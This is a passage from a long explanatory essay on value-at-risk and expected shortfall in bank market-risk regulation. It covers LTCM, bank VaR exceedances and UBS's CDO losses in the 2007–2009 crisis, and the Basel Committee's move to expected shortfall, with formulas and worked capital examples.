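The evidence on capital requirements is strong, but it doesn't settle the question for the limits banks set on their own traders. The 60-day average applied only to capital, and daily VaR rises much faster than that average in turbulent markets. The low correlation was also measured over more than two years, most of them calmer than the autumn of 1998, and correlations can jump for a few weeks without changing a long average much.

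The slow updating that Jorion defended keeps banks from having to sell in a panic, but it also means they can't get a prompt warning from VaR. Jorion wanted to avoid those forced sales, so he preferred smooth capital requirements and criticized other researchers for concentrating on the accuracy of one-day forecasts.

Theoretical models did not settle the dispute. In Basak and Shapiro's model, investors with VaR limits make the stock market more volatile when it falls and less volatile when it rises. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, extended this work and found that such investors tend to reduce volatility overall.

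### Long-Term Capital Management and six US banks

VaR faced its first serious test in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and markets around the world became turbulent. The best-known casualty was Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a US hedge fund. Rahl, in *Value-at-Risk*, described VaR as integral to the fund's strategy, which sought the highest return for the least variance. The strategy worked from 1994 through 1997, but in September 1998 the fund was close to bankruptcy, and a group of banks rescued it at the urging of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

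LTCM showed that expert use of VaR and several good years did not keep a firm safe. This supports Taleb's view that a record of success on average is a poor guide to survival. It doesn't establish which of the criticisms was right, because LTCM could have underestimated its risks, taken positions whose losses lay beyond the VaR cut-off, or suffered because other funds owned the same assets. It also borrowed heavily. Taleb had pointed out a year earlier that measuring leverage requires no probability model, because a firm with ten dollars of assets for each dollar of its own fails if those assets lose 10%. Since LTCM was a hedge fund, a better capital formula for banks would not have applied to it.

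Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002) compared the daily VaRs of six large US banks with their trading results between 1998 and 2000. According to a later summary by O'Brien and Szerszen, the VaRs were too high on average, but losses exceeded them in clusters after the Russian default. An average over the whole period would therefore have made the banks look cautious, even though their VaRs were too low when markets were most dangerous.

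Berkowitz and O'Brien also estimated VaR with a much simpler method, which ignored the banks' positions and used only their past trading results. They used a GARCH model, in which volatility rises after large gains or losses and then gradually falls. It was at least as accurate as the banks' own models, some of which included thousands of risk factors. This suggests that the banks' main problem was adjusting too slowly, rather than a lack of detail. But a bank can't use a model based only on total profit and loss to identify which positions are causing the risk, so the GARCH model could be used to check the internal models but not to replace them.

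### Why the rules stayed the same

The most visible evidence before 2007 suggested that VaR was too high. O'Brien and Szerszen report that studies of Canadian, European and US banks, with data from 1999 to early 2007, agreed with Berkowitz and O'Brien that VaR was too high on average. Other researchers found that banks with higher VaRs tended to have larger trading gains or losses in the following quarter, so VaR was also informative. Supervisors who counted exceedances had little reason to ask for more capital and could easily treat the clusters of 1998 as a brief exception.

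The alternatives were also harder to use. Daníelsson and colleagues observed in 2005 that ES and similar measures had not caught on, partly because of problems with backtesting. A supervisor can backtest VaR by counting the days when losses exceed it, but to backtest ES, the supervisor has to judge whether the average loss on those days was right, and there may be only two or three of them a year.

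The critics also disagreed on a remedy. ES would have answered the objections about coherence and removed much of the incentive to hide losses beyond the cut-off, and the Basel Committee accepted the incentive argument after the crisis. But Taleb's doubts about estimating rare events apply at least as strongly to ES, because it depends on the most extreme losses. ES also rises with volatility, as VaR does, so ES limits can force banks to sell at the same time. Jorion complained that critics of risk-sensitive capital requirements offered no plausible substitute, since the cruder requirements of 1988 had encouraged banks to take more risk for the same capital.

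The Committee's Basel II rules extended the use of banks' own estimates to credit risk and operational risk, which covers losses from failures such as fraud and processing errors. The 2001 response had warned that credit, market and operational risks all have heavy tails, especially operational risk, and that banks had too little data to model operational risk at all.

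## What the measures showed and missed, 2007 to 2009

In the summer of 2007, the market for US subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) collapsed, and losses at many large banks began to exceed VaR far more often than they should have. UBS, a Swiss bank, reported 16 exceedances in the third quarter of 2007, after more than eight years without one. At its 99% confidence level, UBS should have expected about 0.6 a quarter, so bad luck can't explain the result. Sixteen also put the bank in the red zone of the Basel backtest, which starts at ten exceedances in a year.

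### Exceedances at the large banks

Some banks reported VaR at 95% instead of 99%. At 95%, a bank should expect about three exceedances a quarter, or 13 a year. For the third quarter, *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007) lists seven exceedances at Credit Suisse at the 99% level and, at the 95% level, ten at Bear Stearns, five at Goldman Sachs and three at Lehman Brothers. Lehman's three matched the expected number. An accurate model has about a 21% chance of producing five or more, as Goldman's did, but only about a 0.1% chance of producing ten or more, so Bear Stearns's model was almost certainly wrong.

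The table adds annual totals from Jorion and from Northstar Risk's *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015). Northstar sells risk software and took its counts from the banks' US regulatory filings.

| Bank | Confidence level | Expected per year | Third quarter 2007 | 2007 | 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UBS | 99% | 2.5 | 16 | 29 | – |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2.5 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
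| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 2.5 | – | 14 | 2 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 10 | 27 | – |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 13 | – | 15 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 13 | 3 | 4 | – |

Merrill Lynch admitted that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse said it would assume higher correlations between assets.

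Jorion pointed out that UBS and Bear Stearns, which had the most exceedances in their respective groups, suffered the worst losses. But his comparison left out Lehman, which had only four exceedances in 2007 and went bankrupt in September 2008. Northstar Risk explains that if a bank doubles all its positions, its VaR and its losses both double, so the number of exceedances stays the same. The count can reveal a bad model, but it doesn't measure how much risk a bank is taking or whether it has enough capital. *Exceptions to the rule* also concludes from the crisis that supervisors can't use exceedances to predict which banks will fail.

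### Five US banks, day by day

Annual counts also leave out the size and timing of the losses. O'Brien and Szerszen examined both, using the daily VaR forecasts and trading results that five large US banks had given the Federal Reserve. The records covered the main events of the crisis, which began in June 2007 by the study's dating. To protect the banks' identities, O'Brien and Szerszen numbered them and scaled each bank's results by their standard deviation over the whole period.

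The third column of figures below compares each bank's average VaR during the crisis with the correct 99% figure, the loss the bank actually exceeded on 1% of crisis days. The last column is for a benchmark VaR that adjusts faster to volatility.

| | Exceedances before the crisis | Exceedances in the crisis | Average crisis VaR as a share of the correct figure | Exceedances of the benchmark in the crisis |
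| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank 1 | 0.4% of days | 4.0% | 62% | 3.3% |
| Bank 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 8% | 3.4% |
| Bank 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 78% | 3.1% |
| Bank 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Bank 5 | 0% | 2.7% | 53% | 3.1% |

Bank 2's losses exceeded its VaR on one trading day in ten. The worst exceeded that day's VaR by 38 times the bank's average VaR during the crisis. The equivalent figure was 26 for Bank 4 and between 1.1 and 2.7 for the other three banks.

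Over the whole period, including the calm years, four of the five banks had exceedance rates that did not differ significantly from 1%. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run average might have approved their models, although almost all of the exceedances came after June 2007. Even within the crisis, exceedances clearly clustered at Banks 1, 4 and 5. The evidence for clustering was weaker at Bank 3, and Bank 2 had frequent exceedances but no significant clustering.

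Before the crisis, the banks' VaRs were roughly twice as high as they needed to be, or more, partly because the trading results included fees. Northstar Risk suggests that banks also had an incentive to overstate VaR a little, because too many exceedances would raise their capital multiplier. VaR was too low during the crisis, when banks most needed it. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that VaRs were too high again afterwards. The six banks in Northstar's count reported 30 exceedances from 2009 to 2014, when they should have expected 264.

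### Why VaR rose so slowly

Most of the five banks used historical simulation, with about three years of data (750 days) on average. In a record of that length, the 99% VaR is the eighth-largest loss. Suppose a crisis begins and brings losses larger than any in the record. After seven of them, the eighth-largest loss is the worst one from the calm years, and VaR rises above that level only after an eighth crisis loss.

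O'Brien and Szerszen measured the delay by splitting the variation in each series into fast and slow movements. During the crisis, 80% to 98% of the variation in the size of the banks' daily gains and losses came from movements that lasted less than three months. For the banks' VaRs, the share was only 10% to 22%. The VaRs rose together, but over months, so O'Brien and Szerszen doubted that the increases could have caused the rapid forced selling that some critics had predicted.

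The benchmark in the table used a GARCH model, which forecasts volatility from recent results:

σ²(tomorrow) = b₀ + b₁ × σ²(today) + b₂ × e²(today)

Here e is the difference between today's result and the result the model expected. The RiskMetrics update is a special case with weights fixed at 0.94 and 0.06 and no constant. In a GARCH model, the weights are estimated from the data, and the constant pulls volatility back toward its long-run level after a shock. For a normal distribution, 99% VaR is 2.33 times the forecast volatility, minus the expected profit. One bad day raises this VaR immediately, whereas VaR from historical simulation may take several bad days to rise.

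The GARCH benchmark had exceedance rates of 0.7% to 1.1% before the crisis and 2.4% to 3.4% during it. Its exceedances clustered significantly only at Bank 4. It improved most on the banks' own models at Banks 2 and 4, whose VaRs had hardly moved, and did slightly worse at Bank 5.

The benchmark model succeeded partly because it overreacted to extreme losses. After such a loss at Bank 2 or Bank 4, it forecast far more volatility than followed, and its VaR was almost useless for predicting whether the next day's gain or loss would be large. Three of the banks' own VaRs did better on this test than the benchmark did at Banks 2 and 4, probably because banks know their current positions and the benchmark uses only past results.

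Heavier tails didn't solve the problem either. O'Brien and Szerszen tried three GARCH models that didn't assume a normal distribution. These models did slightly better than the normal version at Banks 1, 3 and 5 but worse at Banks 2 and 4. One of them used a Student t distribution and estimated its tail and volatility together. Extreme losses led to a heavier estimated tail instead of higher estimated volatility, so the model's volatility forecasts stayed low and losses exceeded its VaR on 7.1% of crisis days at Bank 2.

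### Expected shortfall in the same crisis

To see whether ES would have given a better warning, O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it from the banks' trading results in several ways. Their most detailed test used the GARCH volatility forecast and fitted a separate distribution, related to the Pareto, to the worst fifth of the volatility-adjusted results.

Before the crisis, this method worked fairly well. Its ES estimates were 1% to 16% lower than the average loss on days when losses exceeded the model's VaR. During the crisis, they were 17% lower at Bank 5, about 20% at Banks 1 and 3, 26% at Bank 2 and 45% at Bank 4.

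The estimates were not always too low. At Bank 2, average ES across the whole crisis was nearly 40% higher than the average loss on exceedance days. Because the model overreacted to large losses, its estimates were highest after those losses had occurred and too low when the next large loss came.

Different methods also disagreed most during the crisis, when reliable estimates were especially needed. Bank 2's average ES was between 0.15 and 0.22 in the study's scaled units before the crisis, but during it, one method gave 3.0 and another gave 10.0. An average of the worst 1% of days depends on very few observations, so a single extreme loss can change it greatly.

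All of these estimates used a model that responded to volatility much faster than most of the banks' own models. ES from a three-year historical simulation would have started from the same calm data as VaR. At Bank 2, for example, the choice of measure would have mattered little before the crisis. The bank's own VaR averaged 0.32, about twice the ES estimate of 0.15, partly because the ES estimate included fee income. Its worst crisis loss was more than 170 times the ES estimate.

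### UBS and the $50bn that VaR left out

At UBS, the largest source of loss barely appeared in VaR. The bank was packaging mortgage-backed securities into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools securities and divides the income and losses among investors in layers, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses and earns the most interest. The highest, called super senior, loses money only after the tranches below it have been wiped out.

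Suppose the lower tranches of a CDO absorb losses up to 30% of its pool, and the super senior tranche makes up the other 70%. The super senior tranche loses nothing if the pool loses 10%, or even 29%. If the pool loses 44%, the tranche absorbs the last 14 points, which is a fifth of its value. Years of small losses are therefore very little help in estimating what a large one would do to the tranche. Jorion compared owning such a tranche to selling insurance against a crash.

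Super senior tranches had the top credit rating, AAA, and paid little interest, so UBS had trouble selling them. It kept them as an investment and funded them cheaply because its own credit rating was strong. The profit on each dollar was small, so the strategy required large positions. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) found that UBS held about $50bn of them just before the crisis, after adding more in the first half of 2007.

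The bank's risk managers regarded these positions as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added nothing to VaR, so key internal risk reports omitted them and most business lines had no limit on the positions' face value. Jorion traced the error to a step called mapping, in which a bank assigns each position to the market prices or rates that drive its value. UBS had mapped the tranches to the interest rates on ordinary AAA corporate bonds. Those rates did not reflect the risk that a fall in US house prices could quickly wipe out the tranches that protected the super senior one.

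Hedges hid more of the risk because senior managers saw only net positions, so a position disappeared from their reports once the bank considered it hedged. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. If a $1bn position lost 40%, a 3% hedge would pay $30m and leave the bank with a $370m loss, but the net report would have shown zero exposure. UBS had also bought protection from specialist insurers without allowing for the chance that a fall in the value of the CDOs would bankrupt them.

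UBS wrote down about $42.8bn in 2007 and the first half of 2008, including $21.7bn on its $50bn position in super senior CDOs. Senior managers didn't recognize how large the exposure was until August 2007. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that anyone had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn a bonus. Those who built up the positions thought UBS was well protected, and some had considered asking for higher limits.

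Stress tests, the main risk tool of UBS's top executives, should have provided a second safeguard. But the scenarios relied on historical statistics, and the bank had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a summary of the bank's own account to shareholders, says that both the VaR and the stress tests used data from five years of "relatively positive growth". UBS also assumed it could sell its mortgage-backed securities within a month at an acceptable price. When that market froze, even the securities it held as a reserve of ready cash lost $1.99bn.

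### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that his firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He was explaining losses at a Goldman hedge fund that had fallen 27% since the start of the year, according to Dowd and colleagues. The remark did not concern Goldman's own trading business, where losses exceeded VaR about as often as expected in 2007 and 2008.

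Under a normal distribution, a loss of 25 standard deviations should occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, offered a simpler explanation for such a loss: "the model was wrong". *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* reports that at least two partners at Long-Term Capital Management excused the fund's losses in 1998 as a "10 sigma" event. A 10-sigma loss is strong evidence against a normal distribution, and a 25-sigma loss is far stronger evidence.

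Under a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail is heavy but realistic for financial assets, a 25-sigma loss should occur about once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues underestimated how much the tail can matter. They anticipated the objection that real losses have heavier tails than a normal distribution, but dismissed it, arguing that such a loss would still be absurdly improbable if it were 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely.

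But Viniar described several such days in a row. If days are independent, even that distribution would produce two in a row only about once in 22 million years. More likely, volatility had risen far above the forecast. The standard deviation in "25 standard deviations" is a forecast from past data. If the true figure had risen to ten times the forecast, each of these moves would have been only 2.5 standard deviations. A run of them would then be unusual but plausible, because high volatility tends to last.

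Banks had been using data from an exceptionally calm period. Haldane compared what he called the "Golden Decade", from 1998 to 2007, with records that in some cases went back to the 17th century. The standard deviation of UK economic growth was four times higher over the long run than in that decade. If share prices had always followed their Golden Decade distribution, the worst month of the South Sea Bubble's collapse in 1720 would have been a 12.7-sigma event. Haldane also calculated VaR for several UK banks from their share prices, first with data up to July 2007 and then with data from the crisis included. He used the same measure both times, and the extra data raised VaR by almost 60% on average.

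Finance executives went on making such remarks. Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* reports that in January 2015 Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, described a jump in the Swiss franc as "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move". Switzerland had just stopped capping the franc's value against the euro. The exchange rate's low volatility under the cap was a poor guide to the size of the move that followed.

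### Which failures expected shortfall would have cured

A risk measure can miss a disaster because it does not reflect the size of tail losses, because its data come from calm times, or because the model leaves out an exposure. All three faults appeared in the crisis, and expected shortfall removes only the first.

| Failure | Main cause | Would ES have cured it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses at Banks 2 and 4 went far beyond VaR | VaR ignores the size of tail losses | Only if the data already contained such losses |
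| Exceedances became frequent and often clustered | Calm data and slow updating | No |
| UBS's stress tests were too mild | Calm data | No |
| UBS treated $50bn of tranches as adding no risk | The model left out the exposure | No |

The UBS position shows why the causes need separating. Suppose first that the bank's model had included a 0.5% chance of losing $21.7bn on the tranches and otherwise no loss. The 99% VaR would have been zero, because the chance of a loss was below 1%. The 99% ES would have been about $10.9bn, half of the possible loss, which would have been hard for senior managers to overlook.

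UBS's actual model treated the tranches like safe corporate bonds, so the worst 1% of its simulated outcomes contained no large loss on them. Averaging the tranche losses in those outcomes would have produced a figure close to zero. To see the risk, the bank first had to recognize that the tranches depended on US house prices, and then to consider a fall in prices larger than any in its data.

### The defense of value-at-risk

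VaR's defenders blamed the way banks had used it. In his 2009 lecture, Jorion argued that a large loss doesn't prove that risk management has failed. In 2008 the S&P 500 index of US shares lost 38%, so a fund whose value typically moved half as much as the index would have been expected to lose about 19%. A good risk model could have included that possibility, since US shares had lost 43% in 1931. The fund's managers had chosen to take the risk. Jorion repeated that losses can be expected to exceed VaR sometimes, and recommended also measuring those losses, for example with ES.

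This defense works for a bank such as Goldman Sachs, which had 23 exceedances in 2007 and 2008 when it should have expected about 25, but not for UBS. Jorion himself concluded from UBS's 29 exceedances in 2007 that the bank's risk system was flawed.

A stronger argument is that banks using the same measure had very different results. Jorion cited a *New York Times* account in which Goldman noticed in December 2006 that losses on its mortgage desk had exceeded VaR for several days in a row. The firm investigated, reduced its exposure and avoided much of the damage other Wall Street firms suffered the following summer. International supervisors who compared banks in 2008 found that those with smaller losses had varied the assumptions in their models, tested correlations and used judgment alongside the numbers. Those with larger losses had tended to apply their models mechanically and trust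 credit ratings.

Goldman's experience is good evidence that VaR can work as an alarm if managers respond to it. But it can do so only if prices move before the main loss arrives. Goldman's mortgage desk had small losses early enough to act on. Super senior tranches barely changed in price while house prices were rising, so a bank that owned only these would have had no early exceedances to investigate.

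Jorion also distinguished "known unknowns", such as poor estimates of volatility, from "unknown unknowns", such as sudden bans on short selling or the chain of losses after Lehman's bankruptcy. He thought risk models failed in 2008 largely because of the unknown unknowns. To measure its exposure to Lehman, a bank would have needed to know which other firms were exposed to Lehman and which were exposed to those firms, and no individual bank had this information.

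This defense is reasonable for late 2008, but many of the exceedances came a year earlier. Mortgage risk was also better understood than the phrase suggests. Researchers already knew that models of pooled loans were very sensitive to the assumed correlation between defaults. Jorion cited work by Gunter Löffler showing that the actual fall in US house prices was within the range standard models would have forecast. UBS's analysts had warned about the subprime market, although they did not expect AAA-rated securities to suffer.

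Northstar Risk blamed slow models and possibly a lack of expertise, and said modern VaR models adapt easily to volatile markets. Northstar sells such software, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The GARCH results partly support its view, since a faster model greatly reduced exceedances at the two worst banks. But even that model had at least twice as many exceedances as it should have, and faster updating could not have corrected UBS's mapping.

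Managers may not have wanted a more alarming number. Haldane described a meeting before the crisis at which British officials asked banks why their stress tests were so mild. One participant replied that nobody had an incentive to show management a severe scenario. If it happened, the people running the tests would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. This supports the view that VaR wasn't the only problem, since the same incentives would apply to a bank that used ES.

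VaR's defenders had a stronger case when they criticized attempts to extend it to a company's total risk. Deutsche Bank used such a method to calculate that it needed €13,611m of capital at the end of 2007, enough to cover losses over one year with 99.98% confidence. A larger loss should occur once in 5,000 years. Jorion thought the uncertainty in this figure was several billion euros, which made five significant digits absurd. The insurer AIG used similar modeling to justify its move into financial products and said it had $15bn more capital than it needed, but it later required a $170bn government bailout.

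Banks and regulators relied on VaR to control positions that could produce extreme losses, which VaR by definition does not cover. Under UBS's VaR model, the super senior tranches needed very little regulatory capital, which the Swiss Federal Banking Commission described as in line with international practice. The bank had other safeguards, including stress tests, credit ratings and risk reports, but they also relied on the assumption that AAA-rated tranches were safe, and they failed along with VaR when that assumption proved wrong.

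## How Basel replaced value-at-risk with expected shortfall, 2009 to 2019

### The repairs of July 2009

The Basel Committee wrote in a January 2009 consultation paper, *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework*, that most of banks' losses since mid-2007 had occurred in the trading book. In the final rules, published that July under the same title, it wrote that losses in most banks' trading books had been "significantly higher" than the minimum capital for market risk.

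The Committee kept VaR but made banks calculate it twice. Ordinary VaR still used recent data. The new measure, stressed VaR, had the same 99% confidence level and ten-day horizon and covered the bank's current positions, but its data came from 12 consecutive months of severe market stress. For many portfolios, the Committee suggested a period that included the losses of 2007 and 2008. Capital was now the sum of two parts:

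capital = the higher of yesterday's VaR and m₁ × its 60-day average + the higher of the latest stressed VaR and m₂ × its 60-day average

Both multipliers were at least three. The table applies the old and new formulas to $100m of shares whose daily volatility is 0.7% in calm markets and 2.1% under stress. It shows the results after the averages have adjusted to current market conditions.

| | Capital in a calm market | Capital in a turbulent market |
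| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 rules | $15m | $46m |
| 2009 rules | $62m | $93m |

The new formula requires four times as much capital as the 1996 rules in the calm market, before the losses arrive. When volatility triples, required capital rises by half. Under the 1996 rules it would have tripled, just as banks were short of money. The Committee wanted to dampen these swings, which can push banks into selling assets.

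Stressed VaR did not capture the risk of default, because few bond issuers default within any ten-day period. Banks that modeled the risk of individual bonds therefore had to add an incremental risk charge, which covered defaults and credit rating downgrades over a year.

The Committee doubted that any existing model could measure the risks of securitised products, so it stopped banks from using their own models to set capital for most of them. Banks instead had to use a table of fixed percentages, except for some actively traded credit products. A bank using the standard table needed capital of 3.2% for an AAA-rated resecuritisation, a security built from other securitised products. For a $50bn position like the one at UBS, that is $1.6bn, about 7% of what UBS wrote down on it. Banks could no longer treat such positions as almost free of risk, but the percentages still depended on credit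 ratings, which had failed in the crisis.

Smaller changes addressed slow and incomplete models. Banks had to update their market data monthly instead of quarterly. If they used a risk factor to price their positions but left it out of VaR, they had to justify the omission. They could also give recent days more weight than the 1996 rules allowed, as long as this did not lower their capital.

These changes became known as Basel 2.5. The Committee's impact study estimated that they would increase average trading book capital requirements by two to three times their existing level, excluding the excepted credit products.

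### What the Committee thought was still wrong

Basel 2.5 raised capital requirements substantially but, as the Basel Committee (2012) acknowledged, "largely built on" the existing framework. The Committee had already started a fundamental review of the trading book rules.

Stressed VaR kept the 99% cut-off, so banks could still lower their capital requirements by holding positions with rare, large losses. Calibrating VaR to a crisis doesn't necessarily remove this incentive. Book B, for example, has a 0.5% chance of losing $1,000m. If that chance rises to 0.9% in the stressed year, stressed VaR is still $10m because the loss is still beyond the cut-off, while 99% ES rises from $505m to $901m. In its 2019 explanatory note, the Basel Committee described this incentive as a weakness of both VaR and stressed VaR.

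The ten-day horizon assumed that a bank could sell or hedge any position within two weeks without moving the price. That may be true for one bank in a normal market, but in the crisis many banks held similar positions and could not exit them.

Supervisors also found it hard to withdraw approval for a bad model. They approved models for the whole bank, and the alternative was a standardised approach so crude that switching to it could raise capital requirements enormously. Supervisors therefore had no proportionate way to respond when they doubted a single desk's model.

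Finally, banks largely decided for themselves which positions belonged in the trading book. Similar risks required different amounts of capital inside and outside it, so a bank could lower its capital requirement by moving a position across the boundary. The Basel Committee eventually listed what belongs on each side. If a move still lowers a bank's capital requirement, the bank must permanently add the difference back.

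### The consultations of 2012 and 2013

The Basel Committee first proposed the change to ES in *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012), a consultation paper published that May. A second paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), published in October, filled in most of the design. It proposed a single ES figure, calibrated to a period of stress, because the Committee now thought that requiring both VaR and stressed VaR might be "unnecessarily duplicative".

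Some of the 2013 proposals were stricter than the final rules. For example, the longest proposed horizon for illiquid positions was 250 days, which was later reduced to 120. The rules scale risk by the square root of time, so a 250-day horizon multiplies a ten-day figure by 5, and a 120-day horizon multiplies it by about 3.5.

The 2013 paper also suggested a test that did not rely on a risk model. A supervisor would divide a desk's modeled capital by a simple measure of the desk's size. If the result fell below a threshold, the desk would lose permission to use its model or have to add capital. The Committee worried about complex products whose prices had barely moved before the crisis, so historical data did not reveal the danger. Such a test could have flagged UBS's super senior tranches, a huge position with hardly any capital behind it. The final standards leave out this test and check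 desks' models in two other ways.

### Why the confidence level fell to 97.5%

The Committee lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5% when it moved to ES. It expected the new measure to capture a "broadly similar level of risk" to the old one, and for a normal distribution the two are nearly identical. If z is the number of standard deviations at the chosen quantile and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve there, then:

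ES(α) = φ(z) / (1 − α)

At 97.5%, z is 1.96 and φ(z) is 0.0584, so ES is 0.0584/0.025, or 2.34 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for the 99% VaR. If the Committee had changed nothing else, a bank with normally distributed losses would have needed about 0.5% more capital.

The next table shows how much the change matters for other distributions, all with a 99% VaR of $10m.

| Loss distribution | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
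| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | $10m | $10.05m |
| Pareto, exponent 5 | $10m | $10.4m |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | $10m | $11.1m |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | $10m | $12.6m |
| Book A | $10m | $8m |
| Book B | $10m | $206m |

Most financial assets have a tail index between 3 and 5, according to Daníelsson and colleagues, so expected shortfall is perhaps 4% to 11% higher than value-at-risk for ordinary portfolios. The difference is large for a portfolio like Book B, whose worst losses lie beyond the value-at-risk cut-off. The change of measure therefore mainly guards against positions whose risk is hidden in the tail, and adds little capital for other positions.

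The Committee also expected 97.5% ES to give more stable results than 99% VaR and often to be less sensitive to extreme outliers. An average of several losses can be steadier than a single quantile. But in a historical simulation with 250 days of data, doubling the largest loss raises 97.5% ES and leaves 99% VaR unchanged, so the claim about outliers is doubtful for the most common type of model.

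### Longer horizons for illiquid positions

The Basel Committee adopted ES in *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) and revised the details in the 2019 version. The current text, *Internal models approach*, has the same formulas. Banks may still choose the type of model, but they must calculate ES every day for the whole bank and for each desk that uses a model.

The calculation starts with a ten-day ES. A bank can no longer scale up a one-day figure, as the 1996 rules allowed, but has to use actual ten-day market movements, although the ten-day periods may overlap. It then extends the result for risks that would take longer to sell or hedge in a stressed market. The Committee assigns each type of risk factor a liquidity horizon:

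| Horizon | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| 10 days | Share prices of large companies, interest rates in major currencies |
| 20 days | Share prices of small companies, gold and other precious metals |
| 40 days | Credit spreads of investment-grade companies |
| 60 days | Credit spreads of high-yield companies |
| 120 days | Volatility of credit spreads |

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a safe borrower. When it widens, the borrower's existing bonds lose value.

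The formula adds a term for each step from one horizon to the next:

ES = √(ES₁² + Σ ESⱼ² × (Hⱼ − Hⱼ₋₁)/10), with j running from 2 to 5

H₁ to H₅ are the five horizons. ES₁ is the ten-day ES of the whole portfolio, and ESⱼ is the ten-day ES when only the risk factors with a horizon of Hⱼ or longer can move.

Suppose a bank owns shares in large companies with a ten-day ES of $3m and high-yield corporate bonds with a ten-day ES of $4m, counting only the risk from credit spreads. If the returns are normally distributed and uncorrelated, the ten-day ES of the whole portfolio is √(3² + 4²), or $5m. The bonds have a 60-day horizon, so they contribute to the steps from 10 to 20 days, from 20 to 40 and from 40 to 60:

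ES = √(25 + 16 × 1 + 16 × 2 + 16 × 2) = √105 = $10.2m

The longer horizon has doubled the total. The figure for the bonds alone rises from $4m to $9.8m, a factor of √6, because 60 days contain six ten-day periods.

Square-root scaling assumes that a loss in one ten-day period does not make a loss in the next more likely. If bond prices instead fell by the same amount in every period, the loss would grow sixfold, from $4m to $24m. When everyone is trying to sell, the market may behave more like this, so even the longer horizons could understate the risk.

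### Data from the worst year

The bank then has to work out what its ES would be in a crisis. It searches a record going back at least to 2007 for the 12 months that would have been worst for its current portfolio. Many of the risk factors in a modern model have no prices from that long ago, so the Committee allows an indirect method. The bank picks a reduced set of risk factors with long histories, calculates its ES in the worst year from these alone, and scales up the result:

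ES = (reduced set, worst year) × (full set, last 12 months) / (reduced set, last 12 months)

The ratio can't be less than 1, and the reduced set's ES must average at least 75% of the full ES over the previous 12 weeks.

In the example, the full set gives $10.2m under recent conditions. Suppose the reduced set gives 80% of this, or $8.2m, and that its figure triples to $24.6m in the worst year. The bank divides $24.6m by 0.8 to get a stressed ES of $30.7m.

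This method removes the worst effect of calm data, since a few quiet years no longer lower the requirement by themselves. But the ratio comes from the last 12 months, so it can be misleading if the risk factors missing from the reduced set hardly move in normal times and jump in a crisis, as the prices of super senior tranches did. In a calm year such factors add almost nothing to ES, so the ratio stays close to 1 and the stressed figure leaves out most of the losses they could cause.

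The worst year also provides very little data. It has about 250 overlapping ten-day periods, and the worst 2.5% is about six of them. Because they overlap, all six may include the same few terrible days, in which case ES is close to a measure of one past event. A fall larger than any since 2007 enters the calculation only if the bank chooses a longer record that contains one.

### Less credit for diversification

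The diversification that banks' models had counted on disappeared in the crisis, so the Committee decided to limit the credit for it. It considered setting the correlations itself but chose something simpler. A bank calculates ES for the whole portfolio, using its own correlations, and then calculates it separately for five classes of risk: interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads. The requirement gives equal weight to the whole-portfolio figure and the sum of the separate ones:

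½ × ES of the whole portfolio + ½ × sum of the ES for each class

If stress triples the risk of both positions in the example, ES is $9m for the shares and $29.4m for the bonds, which add up to $38.4m. The average of $38.4m and $30.7m is $34.6m.

As under the earlier rules, the bank takes the higher of the latest figure and a multiple of the 60-day average. The multiplier is now at least 1.5, half the old minimum, and can rise to 2 if the model does badly in a backtest, which still uses VaR. If the example bank's figures have been steady for 60 days, it needs $51.9m of capital (1.5 × $34.6m).

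| Step | Effect | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% VaR, ten days, recent data | | $5.0m |
| Change to 97.5% ES | × 1.005 | $5.0m |
| 60-day horizon for the bonds | × 2.05 | $10.2m |
| Data from the worst year | × 3 | $30.7m |
| Less credit for diversification | × 1.12 | $34.6m |
| Multiplier | × 1.5 | $51.9m |

The 1996 formula would have required three times the VaR, or $14.9m. Nearly all of the increase comes from the stressed data and the longer horizon, and almost none from the switch from VaR to ES.

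The new formula looks less strict when compared with Basel 2.5, which already used stressed data, with a multiplier of three, and would have required about $60m for the same portfolio before the charge for defaults and downgrades. For a portfolio that is easy to sell, the new formula can require much less capital. The $100m of shares in the first example needed $62m in a calm market under the 2009 rules. If they are shares in large companies, the new formula requires about $23m, plus a separate charge for defaults. Whether the 2019 formula is stricter than the one it replaced therefore depends heavily on how illiquid a bank's positions are.

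### Risk factors with too little data

Under Basel 2.5, banks could model every risk in the trading book, even when they had little data. Under the new rules, a bank can include a risk factor in its ES model only if it can find enough real prices for it. The 2016 version disqualified any factor with a gap of more than 30 days between prices, which ruled out some agricultural commodities that trade heavily for only part of the year. The 2019 version requires at least four price observations in every 90-day period, or at least 100 over the previous 12 months.

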